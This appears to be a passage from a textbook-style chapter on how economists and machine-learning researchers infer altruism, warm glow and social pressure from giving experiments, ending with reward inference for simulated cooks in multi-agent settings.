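The tax lowers $M$ by 6 and raises $F$ by 6, so the sum in the bracket stays at 50 and her gift falls by $6, to $14. The warm-glow giver always gives half of her income, so she cuts her gift by $3, to $17. The impure altruist cuts hers by $4, to $16. Economists call this reduction crowding-out, and here it is 100%, 50% and 67% of the tax, respectively.

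The altruist's one-for-one cut doesn't depend on the logarithms. She cares only about her own spending and the charity's total, and if she was giving at least $6, giving $6 less restores both to what they were. Crowding-out below 100% is therefore evidence against pure altruism.

Crowding-out doesn't measure warm glow, however. Suppose it is 80% for someone with $40 when others give $10. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that this is consistent with an altruism weight of $A = 0.40$ and a warm-glow weight of $B = 0.10$, but also with weights of 0.27 and 0.01, 0.35 and 0.35, or 0 and 0.80 (pure warm glow). These four donors would give about $16, $5, $27 and $32, so we could tell them apart by the size of their gifts, but only if the logarithmic utility function is right.

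Measuring crowding-out again at a different level of outside funding provides a check. An impure altruist's crowding-out should fall as others give more. When the charity has little, she gives mainly to raise the total, which someone else's dollar does as well as her own. Once it has plenty, most of her remaining reason to give is warm glow, which she gets only from her own giving. A pure altruist's crowding-out stays at 100% at every level of outside funding, and with this function a pure warm-glow giver's stays at $B$.

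### Books for children after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowding-out at two levels of funding. Earlier experiments had measured it around a single level, with results from zero to complete. The researchers paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. A foundation paid a fixed amount towards books for the child, the student could add to it, and the Red Cross delivered the books. The students knew that nobody else would buy books for that child, so they controlled the final total, whereas a donor to a real charity has to guess what everyone else will give.

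Each student made anonymous decisions for six combinations of the foundation's gift and her own money, and the researchers carried out one of them at random. Four combinations form the main test:

| | Before the "tax" | After the "tax" | Crowding-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low outside funding | foundation $4, student $46 | foundation $10, student $40 | 97% |
| High outside funding | foundation $28, student $46 | foundation $34, student $40 | 82% |

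The percentages are corrected for students who gave nothing or everything and so couldn't adjust their gifts freely. Without the correction they are 94% and 77%. At low funding the researchers couldn't reject complete crowding-out, so they would have concluded that the students were pure altruists if they had run only that half of the experiment, and would have rejected pure altruism if they had run only the other half.

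Those two results don't by themselves show that crowding-out fell as funding rose. When the researchers estimated both funding levels together, the fall was 18 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not firm evidence. They have better evidence from budgets in which the foundation gave $6 more and the student still had her $40. At low funding, each extra dollar from the foundation reduced the student's gift by 64 cents, and at high funding the reduction was 22 cents smaller ($p = 0.013$). Pure warm glow predicts no reduction, and pure altruism predicts the same reduction at both levels, provided that students pass on the same share of any extra income at both, which they roughly did.

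The average student had an altruism weight $A$ of 0.594 and a warm-glow weight $B$ of only 0.021. Even so small a warm-glow weight could account for nearly all the giving to a well-funded cause. A pure altruist with $A = 0.594$ and $40 to spend would stop giving once the child had about $59 from others. With the estimated warm glow, she would still give about $4 when others had given $100. This is an extrapolation far beyond the $34 that the experiment covered.

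Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also estimated weights for each student. They classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as pure warm-glow givers, and could not estimate weights for the other 7. Six choices per student are few for estimating weights. The method also didn't allow negative weights, so a student with a little warm glow and somewhat noisy choices could easily get a warm-glow estimate of exactly zero and be classified as a pure altruist. The true number of pure altruists may well be lower than 37.

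### When refusing is unpleasant

$B$ captures anything that depends on the size of one's own gift, not only the pleasant feeling that "warm glow" suggests. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues mention a donor who feels guilty unless she gives a certain share of her income. Another donor may give because she finds it embarrassing to refuse someone face to face. She would rather not have met the person asking, whereas a donor who enjoys giving would be glad of the chance.

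DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, used this difference to separate the motives. In 2008 their solicitors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago, collecting for either a well-liked local children's hospital or a little-known hazard research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, stating the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

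If people like giving, a flyer should make them more likely to be at home and to give, and nobody should need the box. If they give only under pressure, the flyer should reduce both, and the box should reduce them further because it makes avoidance almost free. Compared with visits without warning, the changes in percentage points were:

| | Flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | −3.9 | −9.7 |
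| Gave anything | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Gave $10 or less | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gave more than $10 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

When households had no warning of the visit, about 41% opened the door. About 7% gave to the hospital and 5% to the research centre, so a fall of 2 percentage points is large. The fall was almost entirely in small gifts, the kind we would expect from people who want to end an awkward conversation cheaply. The plain flyer did not change giving, perhaps because willing donors made sure to be home while reluctant ones stayed away.

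The evidence for a fall in giving is weaker than the evidence for a fall in door-opening. The fall in giving is statistically significant for the two charities together but not for the hospital alone. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between days and solicitors, giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9%) than without warning (6.8%).

To measure the social pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues had to know how much effort people make to be at home or away when someone visits. They learned this by visiting another 11,900 households and varying the length of a survey and the payment for answering it. They then estimated that refusing the solicitor costs a person the equivalent of $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. They assumed that this cost falls steadily as the gift rises and reaches zero at $10.

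With the hospital's figures, each dollar given, up to $10, relieves about 38 cents' worth of discomfort. In the model, a mildly altruistic woman who would give $1.40 without social pressure may give $8.60 at the door, which leaves her about $2 worse off than if she had been out. A more altruistic neighbour gives about $14 with or without pressure and gains about $7 from the visit. Both give when the solicitor arrives unexpectedly, but only the first would avoid the solicitor if she could.

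The researchers estimate that about 75% of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure. But only about 52% were glad of the visit, because many gave more than they wanted to. Averaged over all households, including those where no one was home, a surprise visit for the hospital left people $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after the solicitor's pay. For the research centre, people lost 44 cents and the charity lost 14 cents. For the hospital, a flyer with an opt-out box would halve the loss to households, to 56 cents, and raise slightly more, 29 cents, partly because solicitors could skip the households that opted out. These figures leave out the benefit to the children and whatever the same people give elsewhere.

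The design can't distinguish pure altruism from warm glow, since both make a person want to be at home when the fundraiser comes. It also can't distinguish people who are indifferent to the charity from people who dislike it and would pay to see it get less, because both groups avoid the fundraiser and refuse to give.

DellaVigna and colleagues considered whether people were simply avoiding a conversation. They argue that a donor who liked the charity but not the solicitor could have sent a cheque, and only one household in the experiment gave by mail or internet. This argument is stronger for large gifts than for small ones, since someone happy to hand over $5 may not bother to mail it. They also point out that a person may enjoy giving face to face but not look forward to it when she reads a flyer. In that case, their estimates describe how she feels about giving when she reads the flyer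 and may be wrong about how she feels at the door.

James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman found a similar pattern outside a supermarket in a 2017 study. When Salvation Army bell-ringers rang their bells and also asked shoppers to give, giving rose sharply, but so did the number of shoppers who avoided them. The researchers think people avoid a direct request because they know it will arouse their empathy. If they are right, avoidance can be evidence of concern for others as well as of its absence.

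### Leaving, not looking and taking

Experimenters have also offered people ways out of the dictator game. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes asked people to divide $10 with a stranger who didn't yet know about the game. They then offered each giver $9 to leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. Of 40 people, 11 took the $9.

No preference over the two payoffs can explain this if people want more money for themselves. A selfish or spiteful person would keep the $10. An altruist, or someone who dislikes being ahead, would prefer keeping $9 and giving $1 to leaving. The people who left seem to have cared about what the stranger would think or expect. In a second study, 9 of 21 people left when the stranger would otherwise learn about the game, but only 1 of 24 did when the stranger would never learn where the money came from. This fits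 both a wish to look decent and the guilt aversion described earlier, since a stranger who doesn't know about the game can't be disappointed by the result.

In 2007, Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested whether people want to know how their choices affect others. In one version, people could take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. The equal split was chosen by 74%. In another version, people saw only their own $6 and $5. The stranger's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking the $6 also gave the stranger more. People could find out which for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. In the pairs where the amounts were the same as before, only 38% chose the equal split.

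Anyone with an altruism weight above 1/4 prefers the equal split to $6 for herself and $1 for the other person. She should therefore click to see the payoffs, because the information is free and might change her choice. Many of the people who chose the equal split when they knew the payoffs must have been reluctant to be knowingly mean but content not to know.

These samples were small, but the main result has held up. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covered 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided such information and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points when people could avoid it. Why people avoid it is less certain. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested directly, with 4,626 participants, whether people do so to protect their image. They reported in 2023 that image matters, but much less than researchers had usually inferred, so we can't assume that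 all of the 40% were looking for an excuse.

In a 2007 experiment, John List varied whether people could take money from a stranger as well as give it. Each person had $5, and the giver had another $5 to share. When givers could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the stranger, 35% gave, and when they could take up to $5, 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley's 2008 experiments also found that people gave less when they had the option to take.

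If people care only about payoffs, someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should not switch to giving nothing just because she could now take money instead. She could switch to taking, but only if she preferred taking to giving and giving to doing neither, which is an odd ranking for an altruist or a selfish person. A more natural explanation is that giving nothing feels mean when it is the least generous option, but acceptable when one could have taken money.

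### Is there a stable concern behind the gifts?

Some researchers conclude that dictator games reveal no stable concern for others. They argue that people give because the experimenter has handed them money and a way to share it, and that they stop when the situation suggests a different response or lets them leave. An altruism weight estimated from such gifts would then depend more on the design of the experiment than on how much the person cares about others.

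Others think that the concern is real, but that people also care how an act reflects on them, and that this changes with the situation. Fehr and Charness accept that image matters but still conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority.

The experiments that inspired the sceptical view also provide evidence against its strong version. A selfish person would not pay $1 to leave a game in which she could keep everything. In List's version with the largest taking option, people took about $2.50 on average when they could have taken $5. The students in Pittsburgh gave about half of their money to the children, although their decisions were anonymous. They may still have wanted to please the researchers or themselves, but concern for the children is the simplest explanation of why they gave less when the foundation gave more.

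Some evidence also suggests that generosity carries over between situations and is not confined to students. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, describe an experiment by Brock, Lange and Ozbay in which people's gifts in an ordinary dictator game strongly predicted whether they would equalise expected payoffs in games with risk. They also cite a study in which a representative sample of Americans gave away 39% of the money in dictator games, while Caltech undergraduates gave 14%. This difference does not fit well with the idea that laboratory giving mainly reflects students' wish to please their professors. However, none of these comparisons let people leave the game, stay ignorant of how their choices affected others, or take money from them.

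One weakness of the view that situations change what an act means is that researchers could explain any pattern of gifts by choosing a new meaning for every set of options, just as they could explain any rejection with a separate envy parameter for each game. They need to measure the meaning without using the choices they want to explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did this in 2013 by paying people to guess how others would rate the social appropriateness of each action. The ratings helped predict how sharing changed between versions of the dictator game. This supports the idea that people respond to norms, though someone may follow a norm with or without caring about the stranger.

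Testing the same people in all these situations would give more decisive data. If those who give most in the ordinary game also take least when taking is possible, and look when looking is free, a lasting difference in concern would explain their behaviour better than the influence of each situation.

An experimenter could also use a hidden multiplier, as van Baar and colleagues did in the trust game, so that only the giver knows whether her gift will be tripled. An altruist with a weight of 0.5 would give only when her gift is tripled, while someone who only wants to impress others would give the same amount either way.

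Self-image is harder to remove as a motive, because the giver knows what her gift does. If she thinks well of herself only when she has helped, she will give more when the gift is tripled, as an altruist would. The two might still differ when they can choose not to know the recipient's payoff, since not knowing could protect her self-image but wouldn't help the recipient. But if she would think badly of herself for not looking, she will look and then help, as the altruist does.

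## Generous choices that may be mistakes

So far, most givers in these experiments have meant to give. But a person can be generous by accident, because she misjudges the options, misunderstands the game or presses the wrong key. An observer who ignores this will count some of her mistakes as altruism.

Suppose a woman chooses many times between (10, 0) and (8, 4), where the first number is her own payoff and the second is a stranger's. The generous option lowers her payoff by 2 and raises his by 4, so if her altruism weight is $w$, she values (10, 0) more than (8, 4) by $2 - 4w$. Under the softmax rule, how often she is generous depends only on $\lambda(2 - 4w)$, where $\lambda$ is her sensitivity, the inverse of the noise $\sigma$. A selfish woman with a sensitivity of 0.5 is generous about 27% of the time. A woman with an altruism weight of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 1 is generous equally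 often, because $\lambda(2 - 4w)$ equals 1 for both of them. A spiteful woman with a weight of −0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.25 also has a value of 1, so she is generous just as often, even though she would prefer to harm the stranger, because her choices are so noisy.

A choice that affects only the chooser's own money separates the three women, as in the earlier example with 10 and 7 pounds. Offered (10, 0) or (8, 0), the selfish woman takes the 8 about 27% of the time, the altruist 12% and the spiteful woman 38%.

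This works only if each woman is equally sensitive on both menus. A selfish woman might have a sensitivity of 1 when only her own money is at stake but 0.5 when a stranger's payoff is also involved. She would then take the 8 in 12% of trials and be generous in 27%, exactly like the altruist. To tell them apart, the experimenter could offer a choice between (8, 4) and (8, 0). The selfish woman is indifferent, so she would pick each half the time whatever her sensitivity, while the altruist would pick (8, 4) about 73% of the time.

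### Any behaviour fits any motive

These tests assume that the woman tends to choose what she prefers. Without that assumption, we can infer nothing about her motives from her choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The paper models the person as a reward function $R$, which contains everything she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. A pair fits her behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

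For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) makes the two fit, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. So if we assume nothing about how a woman makes choices, seeing her give away 3 pounds doesn't rule out any account of what she wants.

Reversing both a person's goal and the way she chooses can leave her behaviour unchanged. Suppose a spiteful woman wants only to lower a stranger's payoff and always chooses the best way to do it. She picks (8, 0) over (8, 4). An altruist who wants only to raise his payoff, but always chooses the worst option by her own standards, makes the same choice on this and every other menu. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) notes that such a reversal predicts the behaviour perfectly even when the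 observer has watched the person at several tasks.

If the spiteful woman also likes money, reversing her whole reward function gives someone who wants to be poor. We could rule out that person by assuming that everyone likes money, but this would not rule out a planner that handles a person's own money correctly and makes mistakes only about other people's. A woman with this planner likes her own money, wishes the stranger well and still chooses (10, 0) over (8, 0) and (8, 0) over (8, 4), just as the spiteful woman does.

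Amin and Singh's remedy of watching an agent in new environments doesn't help here, because they assume the agent acts optimally in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever a machine does on the woman's behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one reward function that fits her behaviour.

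### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle may not rule out the explanation that a person is an altruist who always does the opposite of what she wants, even though that seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

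The woman who gives away 3 pounds might want nothing and simply be built to act as she does. She might want, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Or she might want to avoid doing that and always do what she least wants. Written as a program, each of these explanations needs a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. Running any explanation produces her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. These absurd explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

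A sensible explanation would also have to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to include how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is irrational also differ between cultures and can change when someone argues with them, so Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that any short rule can derive these judgements from behaviour.

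They acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. A full account of the woman's mind would be long, but it might still be the shortest way to generate everything she does. Their measure also depends on which programming languages count as reasonable.

The argument about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning a rational, spiteful woman into an altruist who always errs takes two minus signs, which add very little to the program. If they add two bits, a standard simplicity rule makes the reversed explanation a quarter as likely as the original, which is far too likely for something we would normally dismiss without further thought. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so no later observation can change those odds.

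### A modest assumption about rationality

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped found inverse reinforcement learning, answered this argument on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). He accepts that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, could in principle have wanted to lose every game and been so irrational that he kept playing to win. But if a player resigned whenever he had an obvious win, Russell thinks it would make no sense to say he wanted to win, because the word "preference" would lose its meaning.

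He therefore assumes what he calls minimal rationality, which means that when a choice is obvious, people generally make the obvious choice. If someone takes a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal, we can infer that she prefers the money. We can then move on to harder decisions and learn where she goes wrong. Lee Sedol lost games of Go to a computer because he couldn't find the winning moves, but we know from much easier decisions that he wanted to win.

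Russell says that he and Armstrong don't radically disagree, and this seems right. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which behaviour alone can't supply, but they don't claim that it is hopeless. They say people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. One such assumption, minimal rationality, rules out the altruist who always chooses the worst option, since she would choose (8, 0) over (8, 4) even though the better choice is obvious and wouldn't reduce her own payoff. An observer who also wants to know how much a person cares needs a more detailed model of her errors, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a small mistake in such a model can sometimes cause a large one in the inferred reward.

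The assumption that people understand their choices is most useful when the experiment is simple. Someone who turns down the chance to give a stranger something at no cost to herself probably understands what she is doing. It is less certain that people understand their choices in a game where they have to work out how their payoff depends on what several others do.

### Sharing with computers

In a typical public-goods game, four players each have 20 units and can put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. Each unit a player contributes therefore returns 0.4 to her, a net loss of 0.6, and gives the other three 1.2 in total. When the game is played once, a player who cares equally about the other three contributes only if her altruism weight is above 1/2. A selfish player who understands the game contributes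 nothing, and because contributions can't be negative, any mistake she makes looks like generosity.

If a player knows that the other three players are computers, she knows that nobody else gains from her contribution, so she should contribute nothing whether she is altruistic or selfish. In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban found that people who knew they were playing with computers still contributed about half as much as people who were playing with each other. They concluded that confusion accounts for about half of the contributions in the standard game.

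In a 2013 study by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, some participants put money into a "black box" that returned an amount by a rule they didn't know, with no mention of other people. They contributed about as much as participants who knew they were in a group. When the researchers made it clearer to players how contributions benefited others, contributions fell, although this information should have encouraged altruists.

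Some economists object that playing with a computer or a black box isn't the same game, so people's behaviour may change for other reasons. Someone who shares with computers may know that no one benefits, but be acting on a habit that serves her well with people. Subtracting what people give computers from what they give each other also assumes that they are equally confused in both cases, much as Cox assumed that people's preferences stayed the same across his three games.

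*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) avoided this problem by keeping the ordinary game and changing only the feedback. It compared two explanations for why contributions usually decline over time. One is that people are willing to contribute if others do, and stop when their groupmates disappoint them. The other is that people contribute because they misunderstand the game, and stop as they learn that contributing loses them money.

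Burton-Chellew and Guérin put 616 participants in Lausanne into groups of four for nine rounds. After each round, some participants saw only their groupmates' contributions, some saw only their own earnings, and others saw both or neither. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points faster per round among people who saw only their earnings than among people who saw only contributions, a difference of about 14 points over the nine rounds. People who understand the game can work out their earnings from what the others contribute, so being shown their earnings should not change what they do. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that learning matters more than disappointment. This is the most natural reading, though seeing one's earnings every round may also make someone who understands the game think more about money.

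Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that confusion cannot explain cooperation. They made participants answer questions about the game correctly before playing, and found afterwards that only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood it. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024). They point out that 74% of the participants in the second study got a different question wrong, which asked whether a player's most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. (It doesn't, because contributing nothing always earns the most.) Participants playing with computers also contributed more when the computers did.

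The two questions may measure different things. Wang and colleagues told people how much the others had contributed and asked what contribution would earn them the most. Someone could correctly answer "nothing" and still believe her choice can influence what others do in the same round. Strømland and colleagues count this belief as confusion, and it could lead a selfish person to contribute. But the 74% estimate is probably too high, because some people may have been thinking about their influence on later rounds. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked a similar question about a game played only once, partly to avoid this ambiguity.

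An earlier study by Fosgaard and colleagues, which Strømland and colleagues also cite, provides better evidence. The researchers asked 2,042 participants a question similar to Wang and colleagues', and about 40% answered incorrectly despite having passed a quiz. Confused participants also behaved differently from the others. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between confusion and behaviour, but with only 72 participants they could easily have missed a real one.

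Asking people whether they understood is less informative, because someone who misunderstands a game usually doesn't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they hadn't fully understood the task, and excluding them didn't change the results. If people had chosen completely at random, their contributions would have been spread evenly over the possible amounts, and they weren't. But people who share a misunderstanding will also make similar choices.

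Confusion therefore seems to account for a good part of what people contribute in these games, but how much it accounts for depends on the instructions and on how understanding is tested. It is probably a smaller problem in dictator games, which have no common fund to misunderstand, but people can still make mistakes in simple games, especially if they decide quickly.

### Generosity as a slip

In 2015, Cendri Hutcherson, Benjamin Bushong and Antonio Rangel modelled how such mistakes could arise. Participants repeatedly chose whether they and a stranger would get $50 each or a different pair of payoffs. The researchers explained the choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses one when the evidence for it reaches a threshold. The evidence tends to favour the option with the higher weighted sum of the two payoffs,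 but noise can push it to the threshold for the other option first. Participants gave their own payoffs more weight than the stranger's, so the model implied that some of their generous choices were mistakes.

In the simplest version of the model, choice probabilities follow the softmax rule and a person's sensitivity is proportional to the height of the threshold, so someone in a hurry who halves her threshold also halves her sensitivity. The selfish woman from the first example would then choose (8, 4) in 38% of trials instead of 27%. She would look more generous under time pressure, although she still cared nothing for the stranger. A woman with an altruism weight of 0.75 and an initial sensitivity of 1 would choose (8, 4) less often, in 62% of trials instead of 73%, because her mistakes are selfish choices.

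But a generous choice counts as a mistake in this model only because the person's weights stay fixed. Rawat and Rust describe how economists interpret noise, and under that interpretation the person cared more about the stranger in that trial. Hutcherson and her colleagues' model can also explain why generous choices are slower than selfish ones in some people and faster in others, without assuming that one is instinctive and the other calculated. We may therefore learn something from how long a choice takes that we can't learn from the choice alone.

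### What response times add

Suppose a woman keeps the 10 in 73% of trials and chooses (8, 4) in 27%. Even if she always picks the option she prefers at that moment, we can't conclude that she prefers keeping on average. She may have preferred keeping by 1 unit of utility in the 73%, and giving by 4 units in the 27%, when she felt strong sympathy for the stranger. On average she would then prefer giving by 0.35 units. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that we can never tell from choice frequencies which option a person prefers on average unless we assume something about the shape of the noise.

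Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace this assumption with the well-established psychological finding that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option to the other. In the example, the woman would make her generous choices quickly, because her sympathy is strong when she feels it. If she makes them slowly, she probably has only a slight preference for giving at the time.

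To state the condition exactly, let $p$ be the share of trials in which she keeps the money. Let $F_{\text{keep}}(t)$ be the share of her keeping choices that she makes within $t$ seconds, and $F_{\text{give}}(t)$ the same for her giving choices. Her choices reveal that she prefers keeping on average if

$$F_{\text{give}}(t) \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_{\text{keep}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The condition is that, within any time limit, she makes at least as many keeping choices as giving choices. Suppose that out of 100 choices, she makes 30 keeping and 8 giving choices within one second, and 60 and 20 within two. If keeping is also ahead at all other times, she prefers it. If she instead makes 5 keeping and 20 giving choices within the first second, the condition fails and we can't draw a conclusion.

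The condition works because the choices made by a given time are those in which her preference was stronger than some amount $c$. Let $v$ be how much she prefers keeping in a particular trial, with negative values when she prefers giving. Her average preference is

$$E[v] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(v > c) - P(v < -c)\big]\,dc$$

If keeping is always at least as attractive as giving, the bracket is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. We only need to know that stronger preferences lead to faster choices, not how many seconds a choice takes at a given strength of preference.

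We can infer from this condition which option she prefers, but not why. The selfish woman and the mild altruist from the first example both prefer (10, 0) to (8, 4), so the condition gives the same result for both. It also can't directly show that she prefers the option she chooses less often, because that option is behind once we count all the choices.

Response times can reveal more if we assume that the noise is symmetric. Suppose that a person chooses one of two options with probability $p > 1/2$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the time by which she has made a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of her choices of that option depends only on how much she prefers it on average, even if the amount of noise differs from menu to menu.

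This solves the problem of the selfish woman who is noisier when a stranger is involved. She and the altruist both reject (8, 4) in 73% of trials and (8, 0) in 88%. Suppose that each choice takes 4 seconds divided by the strength of the preference at that moment. The altruist's relevant times are 2 seconds for rejecting (8, 4) and 1 second for rejecting (8, 0). She is slower to reject (8, 4) because it is closer in value to the 10, so she must prefer it to (8, 0) and care about the stranger. For the selfish woman, both times are 1 second. An experimenter could learn the same thing by offering a choice between (8, 4) and (8, 0), but this method also works with data from experiments that never included that choice.

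The method requires many repetitions of the same choice, with the time recorded for each. Researchers can instead pool one choice from each of many people, but this reveals only the group's average preference. Random variation in response times, for example from imprecise measurement, is usually harmless if it is unrelated to the preference. If the data come from a standard model with symmetric noise or a drift-diffusion model, the condition always identifies the correct preference.

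Delays that differ between the options are a bigger problem. If a woman takes longer over (8, 4) just because there is another number to read, we would wrongly conclude that she cares about the stranger. We could make the same mistake if she gives out of habit, without thinking, because we would take her quick gifts for a strong preference for giving.

Even with response times, we also have to assume that people choose what they want. An altruist who always picks the worst option could take exactly as long over every choice as a rational spiteful person. A player who mistakenly believes that contributing to a common fund will make her richer may contribute quickly every time. Her response times would confirm that she prefers contributing, but we would have to ask what she thinks the payoffs are, or have her play with computers, to find out that she isn't trying to help anyone.

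## Simulated cooks observed with different partners

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the payoffs, so they knew how much money each choice gave everyone involved. Someone watching two cooks doesn't know the payoffs. If Ana passes Ben a tomato, she may want to help him, or she may just like to see the pot filled. The observer has to use the same behaviour to infer both what Ana wants for herself, which researchers call her intrinsic reward, and how much weight she puts on what Ben wants.

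Cooking also takes many steps, and each action changes what the cooks can do next. Machine-learning researchers describe such problems with states and actions. In a simulated kitchen, the state records where each cook stands, what each is carrying and whether the soup is ready. A cook can move one square or use whatever is nearby, and each action leads to a new state with some probability. The cook receives a reward at every step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a soup delivered five steps from now is worth 0.59 times as much as one delivered now. The cook's policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

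### Potential shaping

Even if Ana works alone and we know her policy exactly, we can't work out her reward. Suppose she gets 1 for each soup she delivers and nothing else. A second Ana also gets 0.9 for picking up a tomato, loses 0.1 for every step she goes on holding it and loses 1 when she lets go. Both discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the second Ana picks up a tomato and lets go one step later, she gains 0.9 and then loses 1, which is discounted to 0.9. If she holds it for one step longer, the total is $0.9 - 0.09 - 0.81 = 0$. The tomato rewards always add up to zero in the end, so the two Anas behave in the same way.

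This is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. We can choose any number $\phi(s)$ for each state and add

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Whatever the cook gains on entering a state, she pays back on leaving it, so the additions change her total only by an amount that depends on where she started. They also change the value of every action in a state equally, so shaping doesn't affect softmax choices either. In the example, $\phi$ is 1 when Ana holds a tomato and 0 otherwise.

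The two Anas could be told apart in a different kitchen, where tomatoes were slippery and half of her attempts failed. The second Ana would gain 0.9 from every attempt and lose none of it after a failure, so she would keep reaching for tomatoes, while the first Ana wouldn't.

### Two cooks in equilibrium

When Ana and Ben are both in the kitchen, each cook's best action depends on what the other does. Researchers usually assume that the cooks have reached an equilibrium, in which each responds to the other's policy and has no reason to change. In a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other. In a quantal response equilibrium, each cook instead follows the softmax rule, given the other's policy.

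Many rewards are usually consistent with an observed equilibrium, and some researchers try to find all of them, called the feasible set. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that payoffs that are all zero fit any equilibrium. It also cites Till Freihaut and Giorgia Ramponi, who studied feasible sets for several agents and warned that equilibria computed from slightly wrong rewards may perform arbitrarily badly in the real game.

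Barbara and colleagues show that the feasible set can be impossible to learn if the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium. If Ana never blocks the pot, blocking must be no better for her than what she does instead, and it may be much worse. But if she blocks it once in 10,000 steps, she must be exactly indifferent between blocking and what she does otherwise, because nobody in an exact equilibrium takes a worse action. A tiny change in her behaviour therefore rules out most of the rewards that fitted before, and if the action can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect the change. Barbara and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that players take each action they use with some minimum probability, or by allowing the equilibrium to be approximate.

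The softmax rule also avoids it, but leads to a very different interpretation of the same behaviour. If Ana blocks the pot once in 10,000 steps and otherwise always takes one other action, the rule implies that she values blocking about $9.2\sigma$ less than that action, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Under the softmax rule, we would therefore conclude that she strongly prefers not to block, while under the other assumption we would conclude that she doesn't care.

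However, the softmax rule doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has five actions, the observed probabilities provide four independent comparisons per player, or eight equations, but the payoff table has 25 entries. The observer can therefore find the payoffs only if they depend in a known way on at most eight unknown numbers, and only if enough of the equations are independent to determine those numbers.

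### Adding concern for the other cook

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make altruism one of the unknowns. In their model, a cook's reward is her own intrinsic reward plus an altruism weight times the average intrinsic reward of her partners. With one partner, Ana's reward is

$$R_A = r_A(s, a_A) + w_A\, r_B(s, a_B)$$

If both cooks have a weight of 1, they want the same thing, and if both have a weight of −1, one cook's gain is always the other's loss.

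In the model, the cooks know each other's intrinsic rewards, as familiar colleagues might, and each cook puts the same weight on every partner. Ana's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and her own action. The model has no term for envy, guilt or retaliation.

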